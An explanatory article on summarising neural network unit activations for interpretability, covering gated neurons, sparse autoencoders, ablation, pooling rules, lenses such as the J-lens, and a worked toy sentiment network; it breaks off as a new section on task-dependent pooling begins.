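# Summarising Neural Network Unit Activations Across Inputs: Averages, Maxima, Paired Differences and Single Readings

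## Units, activations and what it means to rely on a unit

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer has many small components, each of which takes in numbers from earlier in the network and outputs one number. Training sets the components' weights, and no engineer decides what any one component should respond to. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the insides of trained networks, try to work out what each component responds to. One of the oldest methods is to run the network on many inputs, record the components' outputs, and look for patterns.

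The record quickly grows too large to read, so researchers summarise it. They average a component's outputs, keep the few inputs that produced the highest outputs, or subtract the output on one input from the output on another. Usually they want to know which components the network relies on to reach its answers. Whether a summary helps with this or misleads depends on what information it discards.

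A *unit* is one component of a layer. It outputs a single number, its *activation*, at each position in the input. A *position* is a token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, or a location in an image.

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 that receives the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the previous layer. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The network then applies a fixed non-linear function, here ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 0.666. Another unit in the same layer has large negative weights and a sum of about −3.02, so its activation is 0. ReLU activations are never negative, so a unit is clearly "off" when its activation is 0.

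In image networks, a channel applies one set of weights at every location and produces a map of numbers. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the whole channel a neuron, while others use the word only for a single location in the map. By the definition above, a channel at one location counts as a unit.

### Neurons in a language model

Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that process a text as a sequence of tokens and maintain a running vector at each one. This vector is the *residual stream*. It begins as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer *i* as

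r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r is the residual stream, a is the output of an attention block (which moves information between positions) and m is the output of an MLP, or multilayer perceptron (which works on each position separately). The final state of the stream determines the model's prediction of the next token.

Each neuron in the MLP computes a single number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back into the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a vector that pushes the model in one direction by an amount that depends on the context.

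The number of units needed to reproduce a model's behaviour can depend heavily on where in the MLP they are read. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that could reproduce a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. They needed about a hundredth as many components when they used neuron activations, taken before the MLP mixes them into its output, as when they used the coordinates of that output. They hypothesise that the non-linear function encourages the network to align its computations with individual neurons because it acts on each neuron separately. No similar pressure aligns the output with its coordinates.

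### Gated neurons and negative activations

The ReLU unit in the worked case has one set of input weights. Most recent language models use *gated neurons*, which have two. The commonest design is SwiGLU, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the calculation for a single neuron. Let x be the residual stream after a rescaling step. The neuron computes

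gate = w_gate · x, and in = w_in · x

activation = Swish(gate) × in, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and adds activation × w_out to the residual stream. Swish resembles ReLU with the corner rounded off. For large positive z it is close to z, and for large negative z it is close to zero, but for mildly negative z it is itself mildly negative. The sign of the activation therefore depends on two other signs, and some made-up values show the four cases:

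| gate | in | Swish(gate) | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 | adds w_out strongly |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 | subtracts w_out strongly |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 | subtracts w_out weakly |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 | adds w_out weakly |

So a strongly negative activation has as large an effect as a positive activation of the same magnitude, but in the opposite direction, which means the neuron is far from "off".

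In *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) describe a real neuron that works this way, in the last layer of OLMo-7B. Its output vector points towards the token "again", and both of its input vectors point away from that token. On about 20 million tokens of text, the gate value was positive and the in value negative in 67.7 per cent of cases, so the neuron was subtracting "again". This is unexpected because the two input vectors are so alike that the two values should share a sign, and the activation should be positive, most of the time. In another 17.34 per cent of cases both values were negative, which makes the activation positive. The strongest of these activations often came where "again" was the right next word or a plausible one.

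There is evidence that the negative side is more than a by-product of smooth functions like Swish, which engineers adopted because they make training easier. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) clamped only the negative pre-activations (the values that enter the non-linear function) of a small group of neurons. This harmed the models' grammar and their general ability to predict text far more than the same clamping did on random neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that neurons exert most of their influence when their values are very negative or very positive.

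### Polysemantic units and learned features

A unit can be something other than a neuron, and for several years many researchers thought neurons a poor choice because they can be *polysemantic units*, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023) named superposition as a potential cause. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features of its data than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, so a single neuron helps represent many features.

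If that is right, the remedy is to recover the combinations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network trained to re-express activations as a few active learned features. Given a vector x from the model, it computes

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where W_enc, b_pre and b_enc are learned weights and offsets and g is a non-linear function, traditionally ReLU. Each entry of f is the activation of one learned feature, and the SAE learns to rebuild x from these entries while keeping most of them at zero. A learned feature outputs one number per position, so it is a unit in the sense used here, and one can average it or rank it exactly as one would a neuron. An SAE only approximates the model, though. The part of x that it fails to rebuild is left over as an error that no feature accounts for.

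Opinion has recently moved back towards neurons. Arora and colleagues improved the method for scoring each unit and then found that neurons gave circuits about as small as SAE features did. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has a positive and a negative pole. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it changes as one includes weaker activations, so it is probably best read as a claim about strong activations.

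### The record and its reduction

Whatever the units are, the recorded data form a table with three axes: inputs, positions and units. Each cell holds the activation of one unit at one position in one input. For example, a thousand reviews of two hundred tokens each, recorded on ten thousand units, fill two billion cells.

*Aggregation* is any rule that reduces many activations of a unit to fewer numbers or examples. In the table, this collapses one or more axes. Taking the highest activation within each review collapses the position axis and leaves one number per unit for each review. Aggregation over the positions within one input is called *pooling*. Averaging those numbers over all the reviews collapses the input axis as well and leaves one number per unit. A rule can also keep examples instead of numbers, such as the sixteen texts on which a unit was most active.

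The dataset behind *GLUScope* shows how much a summary can reduce the data. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts, which took about five days on one graphics processor. For each neuron, they sorted the positions into four groups by the signs of *gate* and *in*. For each group, they recorded the number of positions, along with the average and the sixteen most extreme values of the activation and of each of the three quantities that go into it, with pointers to the relevant texts. This reduced more than 20 million positions to fewer than three hundred numbers per neuron. A single average over all positions would have permanently lost the distinction between the four groups.

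Some researchers do not combine a neuron's activations across tokens. When Arora and colleagues trace how a model reaches an answer, they treat the same neuron at two different tokens as two separate objects, because it may matter at one and be inactive at the other.

### When a unit fires, what it adds, and whether the output depends on it

A unit *fires* on an input when its activation is clearly different from zero. The recorded table shows which inputs make a unit fire, and most work on individual neurons has started there. But those inputs may not show how the unit affects the network's later computation.

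*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the token "John" in two unrelated settings, a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when this neuron activates does not mention John, although the push towards "John" is what the two contexts have in common. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the push towards "John" is the reverse of its output vector. Finding out what a unit adds therefore requires its activation, including the sign, and its output vector.

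Even this does not show whether the answer depends on the unit. Later layers may ignore what the unit added, or other units may supply the same thing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that a network represents from information that it uses. Language models can encode grammatical properties that their task never requires, so finding those properties in the activations shows only that they are available. Likewise, a unit's *selectivity*, which is how much more it responds to one category of input than to others, does not establish its causal contribution. The paper argues that the two "answer different questions".

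*Reliance* is the degree to which the network's output changes when someone alters a unit's activation. One has to intervene to measure it, usually by *ablation*: run the network normally, run it again with the unit's activation replaced by some other value, and compare the outputs. In symbols, with m for whatever measure of the output one cares about,

reliance on unit u for input x = m(x) − m(x, with u set to a replacement value)

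Feucht and Bau describe an image classifier in which setting a single "snow" unit to zero lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10 per cent. For language models, *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) takes m to be the log-probability of the correct answer and averages the difference over many inputs. It compares the resulting ranking with one based only on activations, which sorts each unit's activations into eight bins and calculates how much the bin reveals about the input's category. The second calculation doesn't use the model's output, so the two rankings can differ.

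The definition doesn't specify the replacement value, and several are in use. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a reference set of inputs. Resampling uses the unit's value on another input, and patching uses its value on a source input chosen for the purpose. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes methods that replace an activation entirely from those that only add noise to it. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the network. If a unit's activation is always near 10 in normal operation, it is never zero, and later layers may depend on it being near 10.

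The measured reliance on a unit can depend on what replaces its activation, so the figure means little unless the replacement is also reported. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and picked twelve neurons by the effect of zeroing them. Yavuz measured the margin, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and the wrong answer. Zeroing all twelve neurons cut the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing twelve random neurons had no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the same twelve activations with their values from *other* capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, typically about 2.5 in size and only 0.12 away from their own average. The model therefore depends on a steady signal from these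 neurons, but there is no sign that it depends on anything in them that varies from one question to the next.

Ablation can also understate what a unit normally does, because other parts of the network can partly make up for its absence. A large effect shows that a unit matters, but not what it computes. Hu and colleagues describe this as the gap between causal relevance and causal role.

### A small network with known wiring

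In a real model nobody knows the true wiring, so it is hard to say when a summary has gone wrong. A toy network avoids the problem. The one below classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It has four units, A to D, each of which outputs one number per review, and it computes the score

y = (0.5A − 5) + g(C − 2) − B + 0D

A score above zero means "positive". The factor g, which is −1 in negated reviews and +1 in all others, stands for a part of the network that detects negation.

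The ten reviews form five pairs, each with a positive review (P1 to P5) and a negative one (N1 to N5). Pairs 1 and 3 are plainly worded. Pairs 2 and 4 use negation, with "not bad" in the positive review and "not good" in the negative one. Both reviews in pair 5 contain "good", but N5 is sarcastic.

| Review | Wording | A | B | C | D | g | g(C − 2) | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
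| P1 | plain, contains "good" | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 | +1 | +2 | +2 | positive |
| N1 | plain, no "good" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −2 | −2 | negative |
| P2 | "not bad" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −1 | +2 | +2 | positive |
| N2 | "not good" | 10 | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | negative |
| P3 | plain, contains "good" | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 | +1 | +2 | +2 | positive |
| N3 | plain, no "good" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −2 | −2 | negative |
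| P4 | "not bad" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −1 | +2 | +2 | positive |
| N4 | "not good" | 10 | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | negative |
| P5 | sincere, contains "good" | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 | +1 | +2 | +2 | positive |
| N5 | sarcastic, contains "good" | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 | +1 | +2 | −6 | negative |

All ten answers are right. Every positive review scores +2, N1 to N4 score −2, and N5 scores −6.

Unit A is a toy version of the steady neurons in the capital-city test. It is 10 on every input, so 0.5A adds 5 to each score and the constant −5 cancels it. Unit C detects the word "good", and its effect on the score depends on g. C is 4 in both P1 and N2, but it contributes +2 in P1, where g = +1, and −2 in N2, where g = −1. When "good" is absent, the signs are reversed, which is why "not bad" in P2 comes out positive. Unit D is 5 on the positive reviews and 1 on the negative ones, but its weight in the score is zero,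 so ablating it cannot change an answer. Within the set, Unit B responds only to the sarcasm in N5. Without B, the "good" in N5 would contribute +2, as it does in P5.

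## Reading the activations of a single input

The simplest way to use the record is to look at one input on its own. A researcher who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer takes the input that produced it and picks a position, often the last token, where the model predicts the next word. The researcher then sorts all the units by the size of their activation at that position. For gated neurons, the sort should ignore the sign.

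A high activation doesn't guarantee a large effect, since the unit's output weights may be small or zero. So the last step is to multiply:

what a unit adds = its activation × its output weights

For a neuron in a transformer, the product is the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. In the toy network, each unit has a single output weight, so the product is one number. Here is the calculation for two negative reviews, the plainly worded N1 and the sarcastic N5. In both, g = +1, so C's output weight is +1.

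| Unit | Output weight | Activation on N1 | Adds on N1 | Activation on N5 | Adds on N5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | +5 | 10 | +5 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| C | +1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Constants (−5 and −2) | | | −7 | | −7 |
| Score | | | −2 | | −6 |

Sorting the N5 activations puts A first, at 10. Multiplying them by the output weights puts B first, at −8. A single reading is therefore enough to find B, which makes the answer negative, since the score would be +2 without it.

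Real lists of activations are much longer. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent of neuron activations at each token in one Qwen model, and its loss (a measure of prediction error) rose by just 2.9 per cent, which is some reason to start at the top of the list. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested other models and found that those in the Gemma 3 family had to keep between 21.5 and 37.9 per cent of their neurons to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. Someone who reads only the top twenty neurons is assuming that the answer depends on those twenty.

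### Turning the added vector into words

The vector that a neuron adds is a list of thousands of numbers, which people can't interpret without a tool such as a *lens*. In *the logit lens zoo*, mischief (2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns a model's activations into somewhat human-interpretable output, usually a distribution over tokens.

The simplest method is the logit lens. At the end of a transformer, a fixed matrix W_U (the unembedding matrix) converts the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix directly to a vector from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. Suppose it gives a neuron's output vector a score of −0.9 for "John", −0.1 for "river" and 0.3 for "seven" (made-up values). If the neuron's activation is −4, its contributions to those scores are 3.6, 0.4 and −1.2, so on this input it raises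 the score for "John" the most. A positive activation would reverse the order.

The output vector's scores don't depend on the input, so one can compute them without running the model. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, work only from the weights. They observe that neurons that encode one coherent concept have high *kurtosis* over the vocabulary, meaning that a few tokens get much more extreme scores than most. Their method rotates the weights to find directions with high kurtosis. But one can't learn from the weights alone whether the neuron fired on a given input, how strongly, or with which sign.

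### The J-lens

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. This often fails in early layers, and the lens returns uninterpretable lists of words. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published an alternative that corrects for the changes between layers, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in an output vector changes as one number in an input vector changes.

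The procedure has two parts. The researchers build one matrix for each layer, and then use that matrix to read any vector from the layer:

1. Take the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. Compute how a small nudge to it would change the final residual stream at position t and at each later position t′.
2. Repeat this for many positions in a thousand prompts that resemble the model's pretraining text, and average all the resulting matrices. The average is J_ℓ.
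3. To read a vector h from layer ℓ, multiply it by J_ℓ. This stands in for all the remaining layers.
4. Apply the model's usual final steps, a rescaling and then multiplication by W_U, to get a score for every token.
5. Sort the tokens by score and read the top few.

In symbols,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

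where norm is the rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities without changing their order. To read a single neuron, one puts its output vector, with the sign of its activation, in place of h.

A J-lens reading of one input also depends on other inputs, because the lens translates the activation into words using a Jacobian averaged over a thousand of them. Gurnee and colleagues use an average because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with the particular use that the prompt makes of the concept, and they wanted only the general disposition.

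In the toy network, averaging the derivative can give the wrong sign on a single review. The derivative of the score with respect to C is g, which is +1 on six reviews and −1 on the four with negation, so its average is 0.2. On N2, which contains "not good", C is 4 and adds −4 to the score, but the averaged derivative gives 4 × 0.2 = +0.8. This is a harsh test, because the J-lens is meant to identify the words a vector makes the model disposed to say, not to predict the answer on one input. Still, it is a reason not to treat a word near the top of the list as a measurement of what the unit did on that prompt.

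A more practical problem with equal weighting, reported by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, is that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives, which corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster and combines these with learned weights, which mostly exclude the clusters that give poor readings. This weighting, a different way of calculating the derivatives and a filter for spurious tokens together made the lens more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But the result is still one matrix per layer, so it could not give C a positive effect in one review and a negative effect in another.

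Readings vary by layer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, and it output only the count. In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens readings were mostly noise. In the middle layers, they included "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as words such as "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. In the last few layers, they switched to the token the model was about to produce.

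The lens, at least in its basic form, also has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token to write. Most of what the model represents lies outside the small set of directions the lens picks out. An unintelligible list of words is therefore weak evidence that a unit does nothing.

### The "John" neuron and the search for double meanings

Shone and Dunlap found that neuron 2760 in layer 28 promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author. The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention "John", which shows why the multiplication is worth doing.

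The omission is probably due to how such descriptions are made. Arora and colleagues, who used the same collection, explain that a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and the one selected was the one that best helped a second model predict the neuron's activations. A description can score well on that test by capturing the texts that make the neuron fire, and naming the word that the neuron then promotes doesn't raise its score.

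The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, since password cracking has little to do with the Gospels, but its output does one thing. This is partly because its output vector is fixed, so it pushes in the same direction as long as the activation keeps the same sign. But a single direction can still combine two unrelated concepts. A neuron could promote both "John" and "river" whenever it fired, and later layers could then select the one that fits the context.

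Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons that contribute two unrelated concepts at once. They used the J-lens to interpret the neurons' output vectors, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found such contributions in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

That figure is low, which greatly weakens the old complaint that neurons fire on unrelated things. But it covers only what a neuron adds at one time, so a neuron with one meaning for positive activations and an unrelated one for negative activations would not raise it. It also depends on the lens, which could miss a second concept that has no single-token name. Tigges and colleagues classified neurons by the other components they interact with, and found that most have a single dominant role but some are polysemantic.

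Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved across most layers. If so, the coordinates change less from layer to layer than the logit lens's poor readings at early layers might suggest.

There is some practical evidence that output vectors do what their word lists suggest. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using their J-lens readings, descriptions and most strongly activating passages. They then steered models by adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream to change behaviour. This worked about as well as steering methods that need training. Because they used three kinds of information to choose the neurons, we can't tell from this result how much the lens contributed on its own.

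### A circuit from one question

Knowing what each neuron adds is not enough to explain how the model reached its answer. Arora and colleagues looked for an explanation using a single prompt, which asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The prompt does not mention Texas, so the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier used learned features to study this task in another model, and Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether they could find the same steps in plain neurons.

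They scored each neuron at each token by multiplying its activation by a gradient:

score = activation × (change in the output per unit of activation)

They used the sum of the model's five highest next-token scores as the output. They calculated its gradient on a simplified version of the model, with the non-linear steps frozen at their values on this prompt. The derivative is therefore specific to this prompt, whereas the J-lens averages over a thousand prompts. In the toy network, this kind of score gets N2 right, because C is 4 and its derivative there is −1.

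Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5 per cent of the total, apart from 12 neurons that they excluded by hand. This left 257. From these they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | What some of the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "capital" in English, "capital" in several languages, Washington, D.C. |
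| State | 6 | "state" in English, "state" in several languages, statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | all include the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

The groups match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues found, which is striking because the two studies used different models and different kinds of unit. Arora and colleagues list 13 of the 23 neurons by their negative activations, so a ranking based only on high positive values would have left out more than half of the circuit.

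To test the labels, they multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4 and checked the model's next word. Five of the six groups changed the top prediction in ways that fitted the labels, but the "state" group did not. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

This is good evidence that the groups influence the answer in roughly the way their names suggest. But the picture is tidy partly because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions and left out 234 others. Some labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a neuron for words ending in "un" is an odd fit for "say Austin". Arora and colleagues note that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Multiplying an activation by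 −4 can also push a neuron far outside its normal range, so a changed answer shows that the group can steer the model, but not that the model normally relies on it.

### What one reading hides

A single reading doesn't show whether a value is unusual for the unit. On N1, A has the highest activation and adds the most to the score, so it ranks first on both measures. But A has the same activation on all ten reviews, which can't be seen from N1 alone. The steady neurons in Yavuz's capital-city test would look just as prominent in a reading of any one question.

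A reading also can't show whether the result generalises. The group tests in the Dallas circuit all used the Dallas question, and another question might draw on other neurons. Arora and colleagues did check one neuron more widely, the highest-scoring member of the "say a capital" group. They took 50 questions of the same type and multiplied the neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2. In a majority of the questions, this was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. That is much stronger evidence about this neuron than the original reading, but it came from running the other questions. (It also covers only one style of question. Whether the neuron does the same job in, say, a travel guide remains open.)

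Comparing several prompts can also make a confusing unit easier to understand. *do we need sparsity afterall* describes a project of about 20 hours that selected the neurons with large causal effects in the model Gemma-2-2B, then compared their activations across prompts. This often revealed stable roles, such as keeping track of an entity, that were not visible in the full population of neurons. The project was small, and its author is unsure how far the result extends.

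A single reading makes it hard to see when a unit's inactivity matters. On N1, C is 0, so its activation times its output weight or any gradient is also 0, and every ranking in this section puts C at or near the bottom. Yet C decides how the network classifies N1. The review scores −2 because the word "good" is absent. If C were 4, as it is on P1, the score would be +2 and the network would call the review positive.

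Zero ablation wouldn't reveal this either, because C is already at zero. A researcher has to raise C's activation to discover that N1's answer depends on C, and the reading of N1 alone gives no reason to try C before any other silent unit.

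## Combining the positions within one input

A single reading takes a unit's activation at one position in one input. To compare inputs, a researcher needs one number per unit from each, but recorded activations rarely come in that form. If one review has 200 tokens and another has 350, 150 positions in the longer review have no counterpart in the shorter one. Even when the lengths match, the seventh token might be "not" in one review and "film" in the other. Images have a similar problem, because a dog can appear anywhere in the frame. Unless the inputs were written to match word for word, the researcher has to pool the positions before comparing the inputs.

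Three rules are common. For a unit with activations a₁, a₂, …, aₙ at the n positions of an input, they are

last position = aₙ

mean = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

maximum = the largest of a₁, …, aₙ

Last-position pooling uses the activation at the final token. Language models pass information only forwards through the text, so this is the only token that can draw on the whole input. The method assumes that the model has gathered the relevant information there and that the unit responds there. Mean pooling gives every position the same weight, which suits a property spread over the whole input. Maximum pooling keeps the strongest response and ignores how often it occurs, so it suits a property that shows up in one or two places. It also discards strongly negative activations, which can matter as much as positive ones in gated neurons, so for those neurons one can record the minimum as well.

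The table for the toy network has one number per review, so the activations must already have been pooled somehow. Suppose that the sarcastic review N5 is 400 tokens long and ends in a full stop. Unit B is 8 on the two tokens that reveal the sarcasm and 0 elsewhere, C is 4 on the single token "good" and 0 elsewhere, and A and D are constant. Suppose also that the network itself uses each unit's maximum to compute the score.

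| Unit | Last position | Mean | Maximum | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | +5, cancelled by a constant |
| B | 0 | 0.04 | 8 | −8, decides the answer |
| C | 0 | 0.01 | 4 | +4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

B's mean is (8 + 8) / 400 = 0.04. Ranking the units by mean would put D, which does nothing, far above B, which makes the review negative. The maximum reflects B's effect only because the toy network also uses maxima. If the network added up a faint signal of tone from every token, the mean would be the better summary. In a real transformer, attention determines how much each position contributes to later ones, and the attention weights change from input to input, so no fixed rule will match the model in every case.

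### How length changes means and maxima

Pooled values also depend on the length of the input, even for a unit that detects nothing. Suppose such a unit's activations are independent random draws from a Gaussian distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected maximum is about 2.5 over 100 positions, 3.2 over 1,000 and 3.9 over 10,000. The maximum rises because longer inputs give more chances for an extreme value. If the positive reviews in a dataset tend to be longer than the negative ones, the unit will seem to respond more strongly to positive reviews.

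The expected mean of the noise is 0 at any length, but individual means vary by about 1/√n, which is 0.2 for 25 tokens and 0.05 for 400. Ranking texts by their means therefore tends to put short texts at both the top and the bottom of the list. A real but local signal also adds less to the mean as the text gets longer. The two tokens at 8 give a mean of 0.4 in a 40-token review, 0.04 in a 400-token review and 0.004 in a 4,000-token one.

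With noise of this size, the two rules pick up nearly opposite things in a 400-token text:

- A spike of 8 on two tokens adds 0.04 to the mean, which is less than its random variation of 0.05. But it stands far above the noise maximum of about 3.
- A faint signal of 0.5 on every token is hard to see at any one position. It raises the mean by 0.5, or ten times the random variation, but only raises the expected maximum from about 3.0 to 3.5, which is not much more than the maximum varies by chance.

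The exact figures won't hold for a real model. As *Priors in Time* (2025) points out, a language model's activations at different positions in a text are not independent. If neighbouring activations resemble each other, 400 tokens amount to fewer than 400 independent draws, so maxima rise more slowly with length and means take longer to stabilise. Real activations needn't be Gaussian either, and a distribution with more extreme values would make the maxima rise faster. The simplest precaution is to compare inputs of similar length, or at least to check whether the pooled value still separates the categories at a fixed length.

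### Averaging over a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, put the mean to an unusual use. They averaged first and looked for learned features afterwards. They took chat transcripts and, for each turn (one message from the user or the assistant), averaged the residual stream over all its tokens:

x̄ = (1/|T|) × the sum of xₜ over the tokens t in turn T

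They then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to rebuild x̄ instead of the vectors at single tokens. It had 32,768 features, about 128 of them active at a time. For comparison, they trained an ordinary per-token SAE of the same size. On a 200-token reply, the per-token SAE yields about 25,600 feature activations to read, and the turn-averaged SAE about 128.

Averaging activations before applying the SAE gives a different result from averaging its features afterwards, because the SAE is non-linear. For example, a feature might output z − 2 when z is above 2 and 0 otherwise. If z is 8 on one token and 0 on the next three, the feature's activations are 6, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1.5. But the mean of z is 2, so the feature outputs 0 when applied to the average. For the same reason, an SAE trained on single-token vectors works poorly on averages. When Der and colleagues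 tried this, the reconstruction error was 0.355, compared with 0.162 on single-token vectors.

Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* used a puzzle to present the method. A user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant answers 95, though the right answer is 88. The strongest per-token features concerned digits, arithmetic and number systems. The strongest turn-averaged features included two described as incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle and confidently stating false mathematical facts.

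The first feature's description is weak evidence that the average contains the model's knowledge of its own mistake. A language model wrote the description from the turns on which the feature was most active. If chat models usually get these puzzles wrong, a feature that merely responds to the puzzles would get the same description. The second feature is more persuasive because its strongest examples include a different kind of error, the claim that 119 is the largest prime below 100. Changing the reply to 88 and checking whether both features stop activating would be a good test. Der and colleagues also say they chose their examples by hand for the contrast between the two SAEs.

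Der and colleagues' larger comparison used 2,000 turns, with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. In one test, the judge saw the descriptions of a turn's active features and had to pick that turn out of ten. It succeeded 74 per cent of the time with turn-averaged features and 95 per cent with per-token features pooled by their maximum over the turn. When they changed only the pooling rule, summing the per-token features instead, the success rate fell to 87 per cent.

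In the other test, the judge chose which list of features described the turn more completely. It preferred the turn-averaged features 77 per cent of the time, according to *Circuits Updates*. The figure varied widely across four combinations of judge model and prompting method, with the turn-averaged features beating the max-pooled ones in 51, 68, 75 and 84 per cent of comparisons. Der and colleagues consider the set-up that gave 51 per cent unreliable, because its choices were close to random. The turn-averaged features also scored slightly higher (0.663 against 0.617) on a separate measure based on the numerical similarity between feature descriptions and a summary of the turn. The preference for turn-averaged features therefore seems fairly reliable, but its size is less certain.

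The reason for the split is visible in the arithmetic. The vector at any token is the turn's average plus a deviation:

xₜ = x̄ + (xₜ − x̄)

Over the turn, the tokens' deviations from the mean add up to zero, so averaging removes them. Averaging keeps whatever pushes the residual stream in the same direction at many tokens, such as the topic, the style or, perhaps, the fact that the answer is wrong. It loses the particular words, their positions and any signal that is positive in one half of the turn and equally negative in the other. The particular words are needed to recognise a turn among ten, but they matter much less for describing what the turn is about.

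Der and colleagues measured the loss directly by using the turn-averaged SAE to rebuild the vectors at individual tokens. The error was 1.799, where an SAE that always output zero would score 1. The loss also affected their estimates of how strongly features influenced one another across layers. When they checked these estimates by intervening on the model, they found substantial agreement with the measured effects, but less for turn-averaged features than for per-token ones.

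Equal weighting may also lose information, because models don't spread it evenly across tokens. Der and colleagues cite earlier findings that models store a summary of a sentence at its closing full stop, and information about a name several tokens long at the name's last token. An average over 200 tokens gives each of these tokens a weight of only 1/200.

### The best rule depends on the task

In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) compared all three rules on sentences from company reports and news articles. Human experts had labelled 2,000 sentences for each of three topics: environmental, social and governance matters. For each rule, the researchers pooled the activations of four language models and trained a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of activations.

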